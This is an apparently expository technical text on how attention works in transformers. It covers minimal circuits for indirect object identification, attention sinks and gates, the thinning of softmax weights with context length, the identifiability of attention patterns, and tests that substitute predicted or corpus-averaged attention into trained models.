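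Much of the dispute over whether we understand one-layer models is about what "understand" means. The QK and OV tables, together with the position codes, determine the output on every input, including strings that never occur in training. But a score affects the attention weights only relative to the other scores, so we can't work out the output by reading the tables one entry at a time, even in a language of four strings.

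### Naming the right person

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* examines Shlegeris's argument using a trained model. Its task comes from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 small does this with a chain of heads across several layers. The study reduces the sentence to a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker, after which the model must give the name that occurred only once. With six names, there are 60 such sequences. Every training batch contains all 60, so the accuracy figures measure how well the model fits a fixed list, not how well it generalizes.

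The models have no MLP and no layer normalization, and their residual stream has eight dimensions. With no attention layer, the model gives each of the six names a probability of about 1/6. With one head, it gives each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 1/2. Two heads of half the size, with the same total number of parameters, reach 100 percent.

At the final position, the output of one head points mostly along the sum of the two names' directions, so it promotes both. The output of the other points mostly along the difference, correct name minus incorrect name. Adding the two gives

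$$(\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}) + (\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}) = 2 \times \text{correct}.$$

The study calls these heads additive and contrastive. The division isn't perfect, because the contrastive head also has a component along the sum.

Shlegeris's skip-trigrams, which may depend on position, can solve the task, although the study presents it as beyond the reach of skip-trigrams. The first two names each add 1 to their own logits, and the third subtracts 1 from its own. The name that occurs once ends at 1 and every other name at 0. This still requires two heads because, when token and position codes are simply added, one head can't promote a name at one position and demote it at another, as Mess3 has already illustrated.

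Competition may instead explain the contrastive head's attention pattern. The study reports that this head attends to the repeated name's second mention and, of the first two names, to the one that isn't repeated. It interprets this as the head identifying the unique name. But the query at the final position is the same in every sequence, and the keys of the first two names can't depend on the third name, so for a given pair in a given order, the ratio between their weights must stay the same whichever name is repeated.

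Averaging attention weights over sequences can hide the fixed ratio between two names' weights. Suppose one name has an exponentiated score of 9 at every position and another has 1. If the strong name occurs once and the weak name twice, the strong name gets 9/11 of the weight and each mention of the weak name gets 1/11. If the strong name occurs twice and the weak name once, each mention of the strong name gets 9/19 and the weak name gets 1/19. Averaged over the two sequences, the name that occurs once gets 0.44 and each mention of the repeated name gets 0.28, although the ratio of strong to weak is 9 to 1 in both.

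A version without position codes reached about 70 percent. Changing a name's logit by the same amount with each mention can't solve this task, because the logit would have to rise with the first mention and fall with the second.

### Where unused weight goes

In many contexts a head has nothing useful to add, but its weights must still sum to one. It can keep its output small by giving its weight to a position whose OV vector is close to zero. In language models this is usually the first position, which often holds a start marker, and researchers call it an attention sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token in one of their models received 46.7 percent of the attention weight, averaged over layers, and 83 percent in one layer.

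Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, describes two heads that earlier researchers had found switching off. One, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker. The other, in Llama 2-7B, has varied attention patterns on code, but on Wikipedia text it puts its weight on the first position. Shlegeris imagined a similar head that switches off on code instead of prose.

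Ran-Milo's theorem concerns a simplified version of such a head. Each sequence begins with a start marker and contains one trigger token, and every token after the marker carries random content. The head must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the mean of the token vectors so far, excluding the marker.

A single softmax head then needs a sink. At position 1 the marker is the only source and has a weight of 1, so its OV vector must be close to zero. If position 2 holds an ordinary token, the output there is essentially $A_{2,2}\,v_2$, which must also be close to zero. The head can't make $v_2$ tiny, because the output at a trigger in position 3 would depend on that token's content. So $A_{2,2}$ must be tiny, and the marker must receive nearly all the weight. Adding sources can only lower the existing weights, so the argument extends to longer sequences.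 Ran-Milo concludes that as the worst-case error goes to zero, the marker's weight approaches 1 at every position except the trigger.

The proof covers layers with one head, and its conclusion could fail for a layer with two opposed heads. If both heads average over all tokens after the marker and have OV vectors of opposite sign, their outputs cancel. At the trigger, the negative head moves its weight to the marker, leaving the positive head's mean. This layer uses the marker as a sink only at the trigger, where the theorem doesn't require one.

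Training seems more likely to produce ordinary sinks. In Ran-Milo's experiments with 16-token sequences, a single trained head gave nearly all its weight to the marker at every position without a trigger, with little variation across 1,000 test sequences. Every head formed a sink in a model with two layers of two heads each. A model with four layers of four heads each also had sinks, but at least one of its heads gave the marker almost no weight.

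Ran-Milo replaced the softmax with ReLU attention, which removed the attention sinks without hurting accuracy. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of positions after the marker. If no score is positive, all the weights are zero and so is the output.

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, add evidence that attention sinks depend on the task. When they changed only the training objective in models of about one million parameters, almost all of the sink disappeared. This fits Ran-Milo's account, in which softmax heads need a sink for some functions but not others.

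### Gates

A sink acts as a switch on the head's output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this for a design that adds a learned constant $e^b$ to the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as a marker with score $b$ and an OV vector of zero. The weights on the real sources are then the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by

$$g = \sigma\Big(\ln \sum_s e^{\text{score}_{d,s}} - b\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

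With $b = 5$ and ten sources that all score 0, $g$ is 0.06 and the head is nearly off. Adding an eleventh source that scores 8 raises $g$ to 0.95.

Since the sink works as a gate, an explicit gate should make it unnecessary. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) tested several kinds of gate. Gates computed from the current representation eliminated sinks, whether they acted on whole heads or single channels, but a gate with a fixed setting did not. A head evidently must be able to turn off in some contexts and not in others.

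Qiu and colleagues tested gates at larger scale, in models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters. Their best design multiplies each component of a head's averaged value vector by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the stream at the destination. This cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and from 83 to 4 percent in the layer with the strong sink. In the 15-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76. Using the same number of extra parameters for more query heads lowered it only to 5.95.

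Besides removing the sink, this gate makes the OV vector depend on the destination. It acts between the value and output matrices, so a source's contribution becomes $W_O\,\text{diag}(g_d)\,W_V x_s$, where $g_d$ is the vector of gate values. A single head could then let "keep" promote "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", which an ordinary attention head cannot do. Qiu and colleagues attribute the better predictions partly to this added nonlinearity and partly to gate values that are often close to zero.

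*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also reports that gates weaken first-token concentration as it develops during training. However, the gate did not have its published effect in Rizwan and colleagues' million-parameter models. Those models are more than a thousand times smaller than Qiu and colleagues' smallest, so the result may be due more to their scale than to the gate itself.

In a one-layer model, the two kinds of switch use different information. A gate computed from the destination's stream depends only on the current token and its position. It could handle Ran-Milo's task, where the trigger is the current token, but it couldn't switch a head off in response to a Python keyword fifty tokens earlier. The softmax responds to earlier tokens because every source's score enters the denominator. In a deeper model, the stream already contains information from earlier tokens, so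 the gate can use it.

### Thinning with length

Adding more sources has much the same effect as raising a rival's score. If one source leads all $n-1$ others by $\delta$, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\delta}}.$$

The table shows how the weight falls for a lead of 5, and how large the lead would have to be to keep the weight at its value for ten positions.

| Positions | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.94 |
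|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 16.6 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the length, but training on short sequences gives a head little pressure to learn a larger lead than those sequences require. *SSA* (2025), which gives this formula as a lower bound on the top weight, addresses the opposite problem, in which a large lead makes the output depend on one token alone. In a sequence of ten positions, a lead of 9.7 leaves only 0.06 percent of the weight for the other nine.

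Attention sinks also lose weight as the context grows. A sink whose score is 5 higher than every other position's takes most of the weight in a ten-token context, so the head outputs almost nothing. Among 1,000 positions, the same sink keeps only 13 percent of the weight, and the rest goes to the other positions even though none of their scores has risen. This may do limited damage if their many small contributions point in different directions and largely cancel.

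Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that attention weights must thin out as the context grows when scores are bounded. If the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than $\delta$, every weight over $n$ positions lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. They also show that scores are bounded in any transformer with continuous layers and inputs from a finite set. In a one-layer model without position codes, this follows directly from the QK table having finitely many entries.

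The finite set matters because it excludes position codes that keep changing as the sequence grows. With the weights that suit Mess3, for example, scores fall without limit as distance grows, so the current token keeps its share of the attention weight however long the sequence is. Thinning is also harmless when the right answer is an average over all positions, as in the grid walks. It is harmful when a function's value depends on only a few of the inputs, however long the input is, as with the maximum of a list.

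Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of code through two language models and measured the gap between each head's highest and lowest attention scores. The gap averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. With a gap of 5.7, no single token among 4,000 can receive more than 7 percent of the weight. Some heads had much larger gaps, up to 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger, and could still concentrate their weight on one token.

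To see the effect on accuracy, they trained a model with one attention head to find the highest-priority item in a set and report its class. The sets used in training had at most 16 items. The averages over ten runs were as follows.

| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

There are ten classes, so the last figure is close to chance. Plots show the attention weights spreading over more items as the sets grow.

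### Sharper weights and wrong scores

Lowering the softmax temperature widens the gaps between positions' scores, which concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring positions. Veličković and colleagues fitted a rule that lowers the temperature when the weights are spread out, and applied it to the trained model without changing its parameters. Accuracy rose from 53.8 to 57.7 percent at 1,024 items and from 12.4 to 14.0 percent at 16,384. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B with the rule in place helped on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks, though the researchers call the method ad hoc.

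Making the temperature inversely proportional to the logarithm of the context length counteracts the thinning of attention weight as the context grows. Going from 10 to 1,000 positions triples the logarithm, so the scores triple too. A lead of 5 becomes 15, and the leading position gets 99.97 percent of the weight.

Another remedy replaces the softmax with a function that can output exact zeros. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyzes one such family, α-entmax, where a parameter α above 1 sets how readily low scores drop to zero. If $k$ sources share the top score and all others trail by at least

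$$\frac{k^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha - 1},$$

each of the $k$ gets a weight of $1/k$ and the rest get nothing, at any length. For α = 1.5 and a single leader, a lead of 2 is enough.

None of these changes helps if the wrong source has the highest score. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, separates this error from thinning by evaluating trained models at zero temperature, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring source. Thinning was the main problem on a task from the card game SET, in which models judged whether two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand. Models trained with 8 cards on the table were right on 72.0 percent of deals with 364 cards, and on 99.8 percent at zero temperature.

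On the maximum task, Mohsenvand retrained softmax networks of the kind that Veličković and colleagues had used, and even at zero temperature they were right on only 36.3 percent of sets with 4,096 items. The learned scores correctly rose with priority, but each class had its own small offset, between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of the priority range. Sets of 16 items rarely contain two priorities that close, so the offsets caused few errors in training and were not corrected. Among thousands of items, they often determine which one scores highest. The offsets alone predicted each network's accuracy at 4,096 items to within half a percentage point. These networks did up to 18.5 percentage points worse than the published ones, so the exact share of each kind of error may differ in the original results.

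Mohsenvand's own layer compares priorities directly and counts how many competing items outrank each one. After training on sets of at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95 percent of sets at every size up to 16,384, in all ten runs. It stores a vector for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items. Its output is no longer a weighted average.

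## How a predicted attention pattern is tested

A theory can predict a head's attention weights exactly and still be wrong about how the head works, because the weights affect the model's next-token prediction only through the OV vectors they multiply. For example, if a head's values contain no position code, two occurrences of "Anna" have the same OV vector. If their weights add up to 0.6, the output is the same whether the first gets 0.5 and the second 0.1 or the reverse. A theory could therefore correctly predict that the head prefers the more recent mention, even though this preference has no effect on the next-token prediction.

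Adding the same vector $u$ to every OV vector is just as hard to detect. Since the weights sum to one,

$$\sum_{s \le d} A_{d,s}\,(v_s + u) = c_d + u.$$

Adding the same vector $u$ to every OV vector shifts the output by $u$ at every destination, whatever the weights, and a bias in the next component can cancel the shift. For example, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, OV vectors of 1 and −1 give 0.5. Adding 10 to both vectors makes them 11 and 9, which give 10.5. If a bias then subtracts 10, the two heads are equivalent, even though 1 and −1 look opposed and 11 and 9 look almost equal.

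A small weight on a long vector can also produce the same output as a large weight on a short one. Suppose a head attends only to one word and a start marker whose OV vector is zero. The head adds a vector of length 1 to the residual stream whether it puts a weight of 0.5 on a word vector of length 2 or a weight of 0.1 on one of length 10.

Anyone with the model's matrices can compute its OV vectors to see which case applies. The value vectors $W_V x_s$ are not a safe substitute, because doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$ doubles every value vector without changing what the head does. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) explains that only the combined products of a head's matrices stay the same under such rescaling.

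### When the output doesn't determine the weights

The two mentions of "Anna" can exchange weight without changing the output because their OV vectors are identical. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) showed that longer sequences allow such changes even without identical vectors. A head of 64 dimensions can write to at most 64 dimensions of the stream, so keeping its output fixed puts at most 64 conditions on the weights, and the sum-to-one rule adds another. A sequence of 128 tokens has 128 weights, which leaves at least 63 independent ways to change them without changing the output. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive.

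Suppose three sources have one-dimensional OV vectors 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) all give an output of 1, so we can't tell from the output alone whether the middle source has half the weight or none.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In the example, it is (0, 0.2, 0.4) for all three patterns. These numbers don't sum to one, and in other cases some are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that remains a probability distribution. Effective attention also depends on the shared offset. If we add 1 to every OV vector, it becomes (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), even though the new head is equivalent to the original.

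How much this matters depends on which other weights the head could produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative pattern only if the head's queries and keys could generate it. This condition is strict in a one-layer model, because the same scores have to work for every sequence. If the weights don't depend on the tokens, replacing the token at source $s$ changes the output at destination $d$ by $A_{d,s}$ times the difference between the two tokens' OV vectors. That difference is the same for every destination, so the outputs alone determine the ratio of the weights that two destinations give to one source, without the ambiguities above. The Mess3 theory predicts such a ratio.

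### Long vectors and short ones

Kobayashi and colleagues accounted for both weight and length by measuring the length of the product $A_{d,s} v_s$. Earlier work had found that in BERT, the separator token, which marks the boundary between two texts, receives very large weights. They found that its OV vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The product was generally small, so the separator contributed little despite its large weights.

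Brunner and colleagues reached the same result with a different calculation. In the middle layers of BERT, the attention peak on the separator disappeared when they computed effective attention. The two calculations have different weaknesses, but both indicate that the separator acts as what researchers now call an attention sink.

More frequent words also had shorter OV vectors (the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75), but their weights showed no such relation. BERT discounts common words mainly through the vectors, so a plot of its attention pattern would not show this. In a German-to-English translation model, the products of weights and vectors also matched words to their translations more accurately than the weights alone did.

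The length of a source's contribution is also an imperfect measure of its effect on the output. If three sources contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), the two longest contributions cancel and the output is (0, 1). Adding the same offset to every vector also changes their lengths, but not the differences between them. In the earlier example, vectors of 11 and 9 are much longer than vectors of 1 and −1, but both pairs differ by 2. Any two sets of contributions with the same sum are equivalent for everything after the head, which *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) counts among the exact symmetries of attention.

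These results are part of a wider dispute about whether attention explains predictions. According to Kadem and Zheng's *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that very different attention distributions could produce identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter then separated the question of whether an explanation looks sensible to people from the question of whether it describes what the model does. Kadem and Zheng conclude that only intervening in the model can answer the second question.

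### Comparing weights and contributions

The easiest test of a predicted attention pattern is to compare it with the measured one. This is also the weakest test, partly because patterns that fall with distance look alike over short sequences. For example, if each step back from the fourth token multiplies the weight by 0.55, the weights on positions one to four are 0.08, 0.15, 0.27 and 0.50. If the weights are instead proportional to 1/(distance + 1), they are 0.12, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.48, and the correlation between the two sets is 0.99. At a distance of nine, however, the second rule gives a token 22 times as much weight, relative to the current token, as the first rule does. A comparison should therefore use ratios over long distances and include a rival rule. It should also cover single sequences, because an average can show a preference that no single sequence has.

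Comparing the products $A_{d,s} v_s$ is a stricter test, because they are what the head adds to the residual stream. Comparing how the product changes when a different token takes the same position removes the shared offset. If several heads share a pattern, their products must be summed first. A full account of a head must still get the weights right.

Neither comparison tests whether the rest of the model uses what the head writes, and a sensible-looking pattern can be misleading. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied models trained on bracket strings. Two kinds of head were more common in models that applied a hierarchical nesting rule to new kinds of strings. One kind responds to violations of the rule, and the other matches the signs of brackets. Forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens made models with violation-detecting heads worse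 at applying the rule, so those heads supported it. The sign-matching heads suppressed the rule, even though their presence also correlated with it.

### Running the model with the predicted pattern

A substitution test replaces the computed weights with the predicted ones, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures the loss. If the predicted pattern captures what matters about the weights, the loss should hardly rise. In an early version of this test, *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced each head's attention weights with their average over a corpus and used the drop in performance to measure how much a pretrained model depends on input-specific attention.

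The two kinds of belief in the Mess3 example hardly differed in loss, so a pattern could be noticeably wrong and still add almost nothing to the loss. The increase in loss from the predicted pattern is therefore more informative when compared with the increase from a deliberately crude one, such as equal weights. Redundancy is another problem, which Kadem and Zheng discuss for the removal of heads. If two heads do the same job, disabling either one may have little effect even though disabling both would seriously harm performance.

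Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, used substitution to save computation, but their results also show which heads have nearly fixed patterns. Halfway through training, they measured how much each head's attention weights varied between inputs. They replaced the weights of the least variable heads with fixed ones, fitted to each head's average, and continued training. The fixed weights have the form

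$$A_{d,s} \propto e^{\alpha(s) + \rho(d-s)},$$

with one learned preference $\alpha$ for each source position and another, $\rho$, for each distance. This includes the patterns derived for Mess3, where $\alpha$ is zero and $\rho$ falls by the same amount with each step. It also includes an attention sink, which needs only a large $\alpha$ at the first position.

Fixing the attention weights of 25 percent of the heads raised perplexity by 0.77 percent in a model with 124 million parameters, and by 0.51 percent in one with a billion. Choosing the heads at random, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the increase in the smaller model. The chosen heads were mostly in the earlier layers, and they spread their attention widely. They put 19 percent of their weight on the 64 most recent tokens, compared with 41 percent for other heads in the same layers. After the same amount of training,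 removing these heads raised perplexity more than fixing their weights did, so their averages were still useful.

This procedure is a weak test of a particular pattern, though, because training continues after the replacement, and the OV vectors and the rest of the model can adapt to whatever pattern they receive. Li and colleagues also tried random preferences for positions and distances in place of the fitted ones. With up to a quarter of the heads replaced, the results differed only slightly. Testing whether a head's predicted weights are right requires substituting them into a trained model without further training.

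### Changing the data

The strongest test is to predict how the pattern will change when the training data change, then train new models and check. A theory with one adjustable decay rate can fit almost any head whose weights fall with distance. It is much harder to predict the rate from $x$ alone, without fitting anything, as the Mess3 theory does. The grid walks and the kernel regression experiments allow tests of this kind. Changing the endpoint of the grid walks should not change the running average, and steeper functions in kernel regression should narrow the window.

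Only a match to the predicted decay rate favors Mess3's eigenvalue over rival explanations, because any theory in which old tokens lose relevance predicts slower decay when the hidden state changes less often.

A language model has no single parameter like $x$ to adjust, and training a large model many times is expensive, so researchers can vary the amount of training instead. The derivation by Im and colleagues predicts what a model's attention should contain early in training, and public checkpoints allow substitution tests from the first training steps to the last.

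### Replacing attention with its corpus average

Adler and colleagues carried out such a test in September 2026. They call their method a mean-field analysis because it replaces many particular interactions with their average, taken over pairs of tokens instead of pairs of positions. For tokens $b$ and $a$, $P(b,a)$ is the mean total attention weight on earlier copies of $a$ across all places in a corpus where the current token is $b$, counting the weight as zero where there are no earlier copies. Each row of $P$ sums to one, so it is a valid set of attention weights.

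A head contributes a product of weights and vectors, and the average of a product is not in general the product of the averages. If $u_a$ is the average OV vector of the copies of $a$, weighted by their attention, then

$$\text{mean}(w_a u_a) = P(b,a)\,\text{mean}(u_a) + \text{Cov}(w_a, u_a).$$

The covariance measures whether the head gives $a$ more weight when $a$ carries particular content. In a deep model, the OV vector of "bank" can depend on whether the text is about rivers or money. Suppose the vector is 1 in half the contexts, where the head gives "bank" a weight of 0.6, and −1 in the other half, where the weight is 0.2. The average contribution is $(0.6 - 0.2)/2 = 0.2$. The average weight is 0.4 but the average vector is 0, so their product is 0 and the whole contribution comes from the covariance.

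In a one-layer model whose values contain no position code, "bank" has the same OV vector at every position, so the covariance is exactly zero. Assuming that the covariance is negligible in a deep model means treating each head, in this respect, like a head in a one-layer model.

To run the model on real text, Adler and colleagues need weights for each particular context. They divide $P(b,a)$ by the average number of copies of $a$ that $b$ can attend to, which gives a weight per copy, $W(b,a)$. If the context contains $n_a$ copies of $a$, the substituted weight is

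$$\hat A_{b,a} = \frac{n_a\, W(b,a)}{\sum_{a'} n_{a'}\, W(b,a')}.$$

If a context contains two copies of one token with $W = 0.1$ each and one copy of another with $W = 0.3$, the two copies together get 0.2/0.5 of the weight and the other token gets 0.3/0.5. The substitution also replaces each OV vector with the corpus average for its token.

The formula has the same form as the softmax in a one-layer model without position codes, where $W(b,a)$ would be the exponentiated score. The substitution therefore tests whether each head could work using only one number for each pair of tokens and one vector for each token, which is all the QK and OV tables contain. But Adler and colleagues measure these quantities separately at every layer, so a token's vector already includes whatever earlier layers add to it on average. The order of the earlier tokens has no effect on the result.

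(Because of the division, the weights are slightly biased, typically 5 to 7 percent too low for common tokens and too high for the first position. Adler and colleagues derived corrected weights, and their main results didn't change.)

### When the substitution starts to cost something

They tested three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints each. At every checkpoint, they replaced the output of all heads wherever the current token was one of the 1,000 most common, which covers about 65 percent of positions. At the other positions, the model computed the head outputs itself. Extending the list to 4,000 tokens, or 80 percent of positions, gave similar results.

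Up to about step 100, the substitution changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, while the loss fell by more than three nats. The loss added by the substitution rose sharply from about step 128 and kept rising through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in these models and begin to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The rise came after the same amount of data in all three models, although the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest. By the end of training, the larger models had lower losses, but all three performed about equally well with the substitution, so the larger models' advantage evidently lies in what the token averages leave out.

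The early agreement is a weak test of the predicted pattern, because equal weights would probably have passed it too. At initialization, a head's attention varies by only about a factor of 1.5 between tokens, compared with more than 20 at the end of training, and the averages hardly change before step 128. The result does confirm, in real language models, the order of events that Im and colleagues derived, in which the attention scores develop last.

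Induction also explains only part of the later rise in the substitution's effect. Adler and colleagues compared each head's departure from its average with a separate measure of induction, for all 144 heads of the smallest model. The rank correlation was not significantly different from zero through step 256, although the substitution's effect had already begun to grow. The correlation was 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 as induction heads formed. The substitution ignores word order, so its effect would also grow if a head merely learned to prefer recent tokens.

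The increase in loss is large in fully trained models. The table gives it in nats for 48 to 60 prompts of each kind.

| Prompt | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, with a repeated passage | 9.19 | 14.01 |
| Five worked examples of a task | 9.90 | 18.02 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens, nothing repeated | −0.82 | 2.00 |

An increase in loss of 2.36 nats multiplies perplexity by more than ten. Shuffling the context of the web text while leaving the models' attention intact raised loss by about as much (2.53 and 2.72 nats). Adler and colleagues describe the substitution as harmless when the next token is unpredictable. That holds for GPT-2, but in Gemma-2 the substitution raised loss almost as much on random tokens as on web text. They note elsewhere that random sequences are unlike the corpus used to compute the averages, which may explain the Gemma-2 result.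 A large increase in loss can therefore also mean that the averages don't fit the text.

### Predicting average representations

The same averages work better for predicting how the mean representation of each token changes from layer to layer. Adler and colleagues start from the token embeddings. At every layer, each head adds the average OV vectors weighted by $P$, and the MLP then acts once on the result. The calculation uses the model's own matrices and the measured $P$, without running the model on a text or correcting the results along the way.

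The test compares the predicted and true means by cosine similarity, after subtracting the overall mean so that a shared offset can't inflate the score. The table shows the results averaged over all layers.

| Attention weights used | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured averages $P$ | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Counts of nearby words in the corpus | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| The same average row for every current token | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
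| Token alone, after a start marker | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The last row is an important comparison because running a token through the network without any context already achieves much of the accuracy. The measured weights improve on it in every model, most clearly in Qwen. They also do better than word counts, so the heads have learned more than which words occur together. Adler and colleagues trace Qwen's very large errors with word counts to a numerical instability in its first layer, so that entry is a poor measure of how well word counts predict. The predictions remain approximate, with a typical error of 43 percent of a token's typical distance from the overall mean in GPT-2 and 64 percent in Qwen.

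Most of the error comes from the MLPs. The method applies each MLP to an average input, which is different from averaging the MLP's outputs, and this step lost more accuracy per layer than any part of the treatment of attention. This also explains why the method predicted the mean representations of two Llama models much less accurately, although it predicted their attention outputs as accurately as those of the other three models.

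Leaving out the covariance lowered similarity by at most about 0.005 per layer. The covariance may still matter in any given text. If a head moves different content in different contexts, most of that content can cancel in the mean, and this test measures only the mean. The same assumption can therefore work well for average representations and fail badly for the loss.

The averages also depend on the corpus. For GPT-2 on modern web text, the similarity was 0.91 with attention averages from web text, 0.83 with averages from books published before 1919, and 0.80 with no context.

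### Where one-layer readings carry over

A table with one OV vector per token best describes the first layers of a deep model. Gemma-2 uses rotary position codes, so a token's input to the first layer is the same wherever it occurs. GPT-2 adds position codes to the embeddings, and token identity explains about 90 percent of the variance at the input, by a measure that weights every dimension equally. This share falls to about 25 percent by the last layer, so a late head that attends to "bank" receives a vector that depends mostly on the surrounding text.

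The weights also depart from their averages. Adler and colleagues split each head's deviation into a part due to unusual weights and a part due to unusual vectors. On web text, the weights accounted for somewhat more than half of the deviation in both GPT-2 and Gemma-2.

Some of this departure can arise in a single layer. Of the seven GPT-2 heads with the largest deviations, five are in the second and third layers and mainly move position codes. A one-layer model trained on Mess3 would also fail the substitution, because its attention weights depend on distance and the averages ignore order. Failing the substitution therefore rules out a description in terms of tokens alone, but other single-layer descriptions may still hold.

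A low deviation can also mislead. To rank heads, Adler and colleagues averaged each head's output over contexts before comparing it with the prediction. Heads that attend to the previous token had some of the lowest deviations, so token averages seemed to describe them well. In any single context, however, the averages predict such a head badly, because the head puts nearly all its weight on one position while the prediction spreads the weight over every token present. These errors cancel only because the previous token follows ordinary bigram statistics over a whole corpus.

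Li and colleagues' fixed patterns have the opposite limitation, since they depend on positions and distances but not on tokens. They would describe a previous-token head almost perfectly. But the score in a one-layer model can depend on both position and token. A substitute that combined a preference for each pair of tokens with a preference for each distance would be a fairer test of whether a head deep in a language model still works like one in a single layer. An induction head would fail even that test, because the weight it gives a token depends on the token just before that one.
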